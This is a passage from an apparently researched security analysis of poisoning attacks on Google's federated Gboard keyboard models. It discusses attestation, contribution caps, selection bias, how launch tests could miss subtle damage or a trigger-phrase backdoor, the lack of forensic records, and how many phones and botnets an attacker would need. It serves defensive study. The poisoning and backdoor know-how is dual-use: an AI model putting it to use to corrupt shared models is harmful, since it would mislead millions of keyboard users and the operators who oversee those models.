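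Before uploading, a phone checks that the key it encrypts with comes from approved software and that a public log lists the programs allowed to read the data. The hardware releases the decryption key only to those programs.

Daly and colleagues present this as an improvement in privacy and efficiency, but it also affects security. An attacker can no longer choose an update directly and must instead find data that produce it. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi showed that poisoned data can sometimes produce the update an attacker wants, but the server now caps each client's contribution, so the attacker can't switch the cap off. The server also decides how often to use each upload. In one run of 5,000 rounds, it used no phone's data more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system.

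The old system also favoured some phones. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could exploit this by keeping its phones plugged in and on wi-fi all day. If it controlled 0.1% of the 35.5 million phones and all of them were picked, they would make up about 0.4% of contributors. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, with no such bias.

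The new design could also make robust aggregation compatible with privacy. A program inside the protected hardware can read each upload separately, so it could compute a trimmed mean or compare clients without showing anyone their data. Daly and colleagues don't describe such a rule. Attackers could also learn the rule from the public log, which includes the program. An operator can keep a step secret only if it processes each user's data separately, so the operator could hide a check on individual uploads but not a comparison between them.

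The paper explains how phones verify the server, but not how the server verifies phones. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a related Google system that collects statistics instead of training models. They acknowledge that its key service doesn't prevent someone from injecting fake inputs. They are concerned about privacy, since an operator could surround one person's data with fakes to single it out, and they rely on added noise to prevent that. The noise doesn't stop fake inputs from biasing the result. The system also treats each upload as a separate contributor, so a device that uploaded ten times would count as ten.

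### Tests before release

Google doesn't use a Gboard model for suggestions while training it. Once training ends, Google gives the model to some users and compares their typing with that of users who have the existing model. In the 2026 test, each group had 3.5 million devices, and Google measured how fast people typed and how often they changed a word. The new model did about as well as the existing one on these measures.

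A test like this would reveal a ruined model before most users received it. This supports the assumption in the production simulations that an operator would notice a collapse and return to an earlier model. But a slightly worse model could still be launched. In Xu and colleagues' tests, users picked suggestions from one new US English model 0.3% less often than those from its predecessor, and Google launched it anyway because it offered better privacy. An attack that did the same amount of damage would look like an ordinary effect of stronger privacy protection.

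A backdoor could pass too, such as one that makes the keyboard suggest a certain company after a phrase that few people type.

### Why silence about attacks is weak evidence

Google's papers from 2019, 2023 and 2026 describe no poisoning of the live system. This is some evidence that no large, obvious attack occurred, but little evidence about smaller ones.

An operator may not notice that an attack has reduced its model's accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would be 85% accurate without an attack but is 78% to 82% accurate with one. The operator has no reliable benchmark for its own users' data, so it may conclude that 82% is the best it can do. The researchers suggest that a competitor might want to cause this kind of damage.

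Privacy measures also remove the evidence an investigator would need. Google's 2019 system combined updates in memory and never stored individual ones, so that nobody could steal them. If Google had found a backdoor, it would have had no record of which phones sent the updates that planted it. Secure aggregation would also leave no such record. An operator that finds an attack may also prefer not to publicise it.

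### How many devices an attacker could control

Gboard had more than a billion installations in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). For a billion phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning would be a million of them, and their limit of 0.01% for model poisoning would be 100,000.

Google trains separate models for different languages and countries, so the attacker's share depends on the number of phones in each group. The table uses Xu and colleagues' estimates from 2023.

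| Gboard model | Estimated phones | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 830,000 | 830 | 83 |
| English, UK | 2.38 million | 2,380 | 238 |
| English, India | 7.72 million | 7,720 | 772 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 16,600 | 1,660 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a price of $25 per phone, so 83 phones would cost about $2,100 and 830 would cost about $21,000. The attacker would still have to defeat attestation to alter updates.

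Botnets show how many devices criminals can already control. The Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million Android devices by January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices* (2026). That is more than twice the million devices in 0.1% of a billion. However, Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that a vast number of them were unofficial Android TV boxes, not phones running Gboard. The comparison therefore shows how large a botnet can get, but not that its owners had access to a federated system.

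Infections also cluster by country. Most of Kimwolf's were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, so a botnet's share of one country's devices can be much higher than its share worldwide. That matters when an operator trains a separate model for each country.

Kimwolf's operators made money by selling app installs, DDoS attacks, and access to victims' internet connections. This fits Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that anyone who controls so many devices has more profitable things to do than poison a model. But renting out the connections could make poisoning cheaper for others. For as little as $1,400 a month with unlimited traffic, a renter can make fake clients appear to come from ordinary homes in many places. An open sensor network that screened clients by IP address would have trouble spotting them, although hardware attestation could still keep them out.

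Seizing a botnet's infrastructure doesn't always stop the botnet. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that authorities seized the Kimwolf botnet's infrastructure in March 2026 and an arrest followed in May, but a new version had been running since February.

In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled another botnet, XCPE, made up of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the action probably also cut off access to more than 10 million other compromised systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines. Google concluded that the boxes' manufacturer had installed the malware itself. Attestation may not help in such a case, because a device can prove that it runs the software its manufacturer approved and still be under an attacker's control. If an operator buys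 all the cameras or gateways in an edge network from one supplier, most of the devices could be malicious from the first day.
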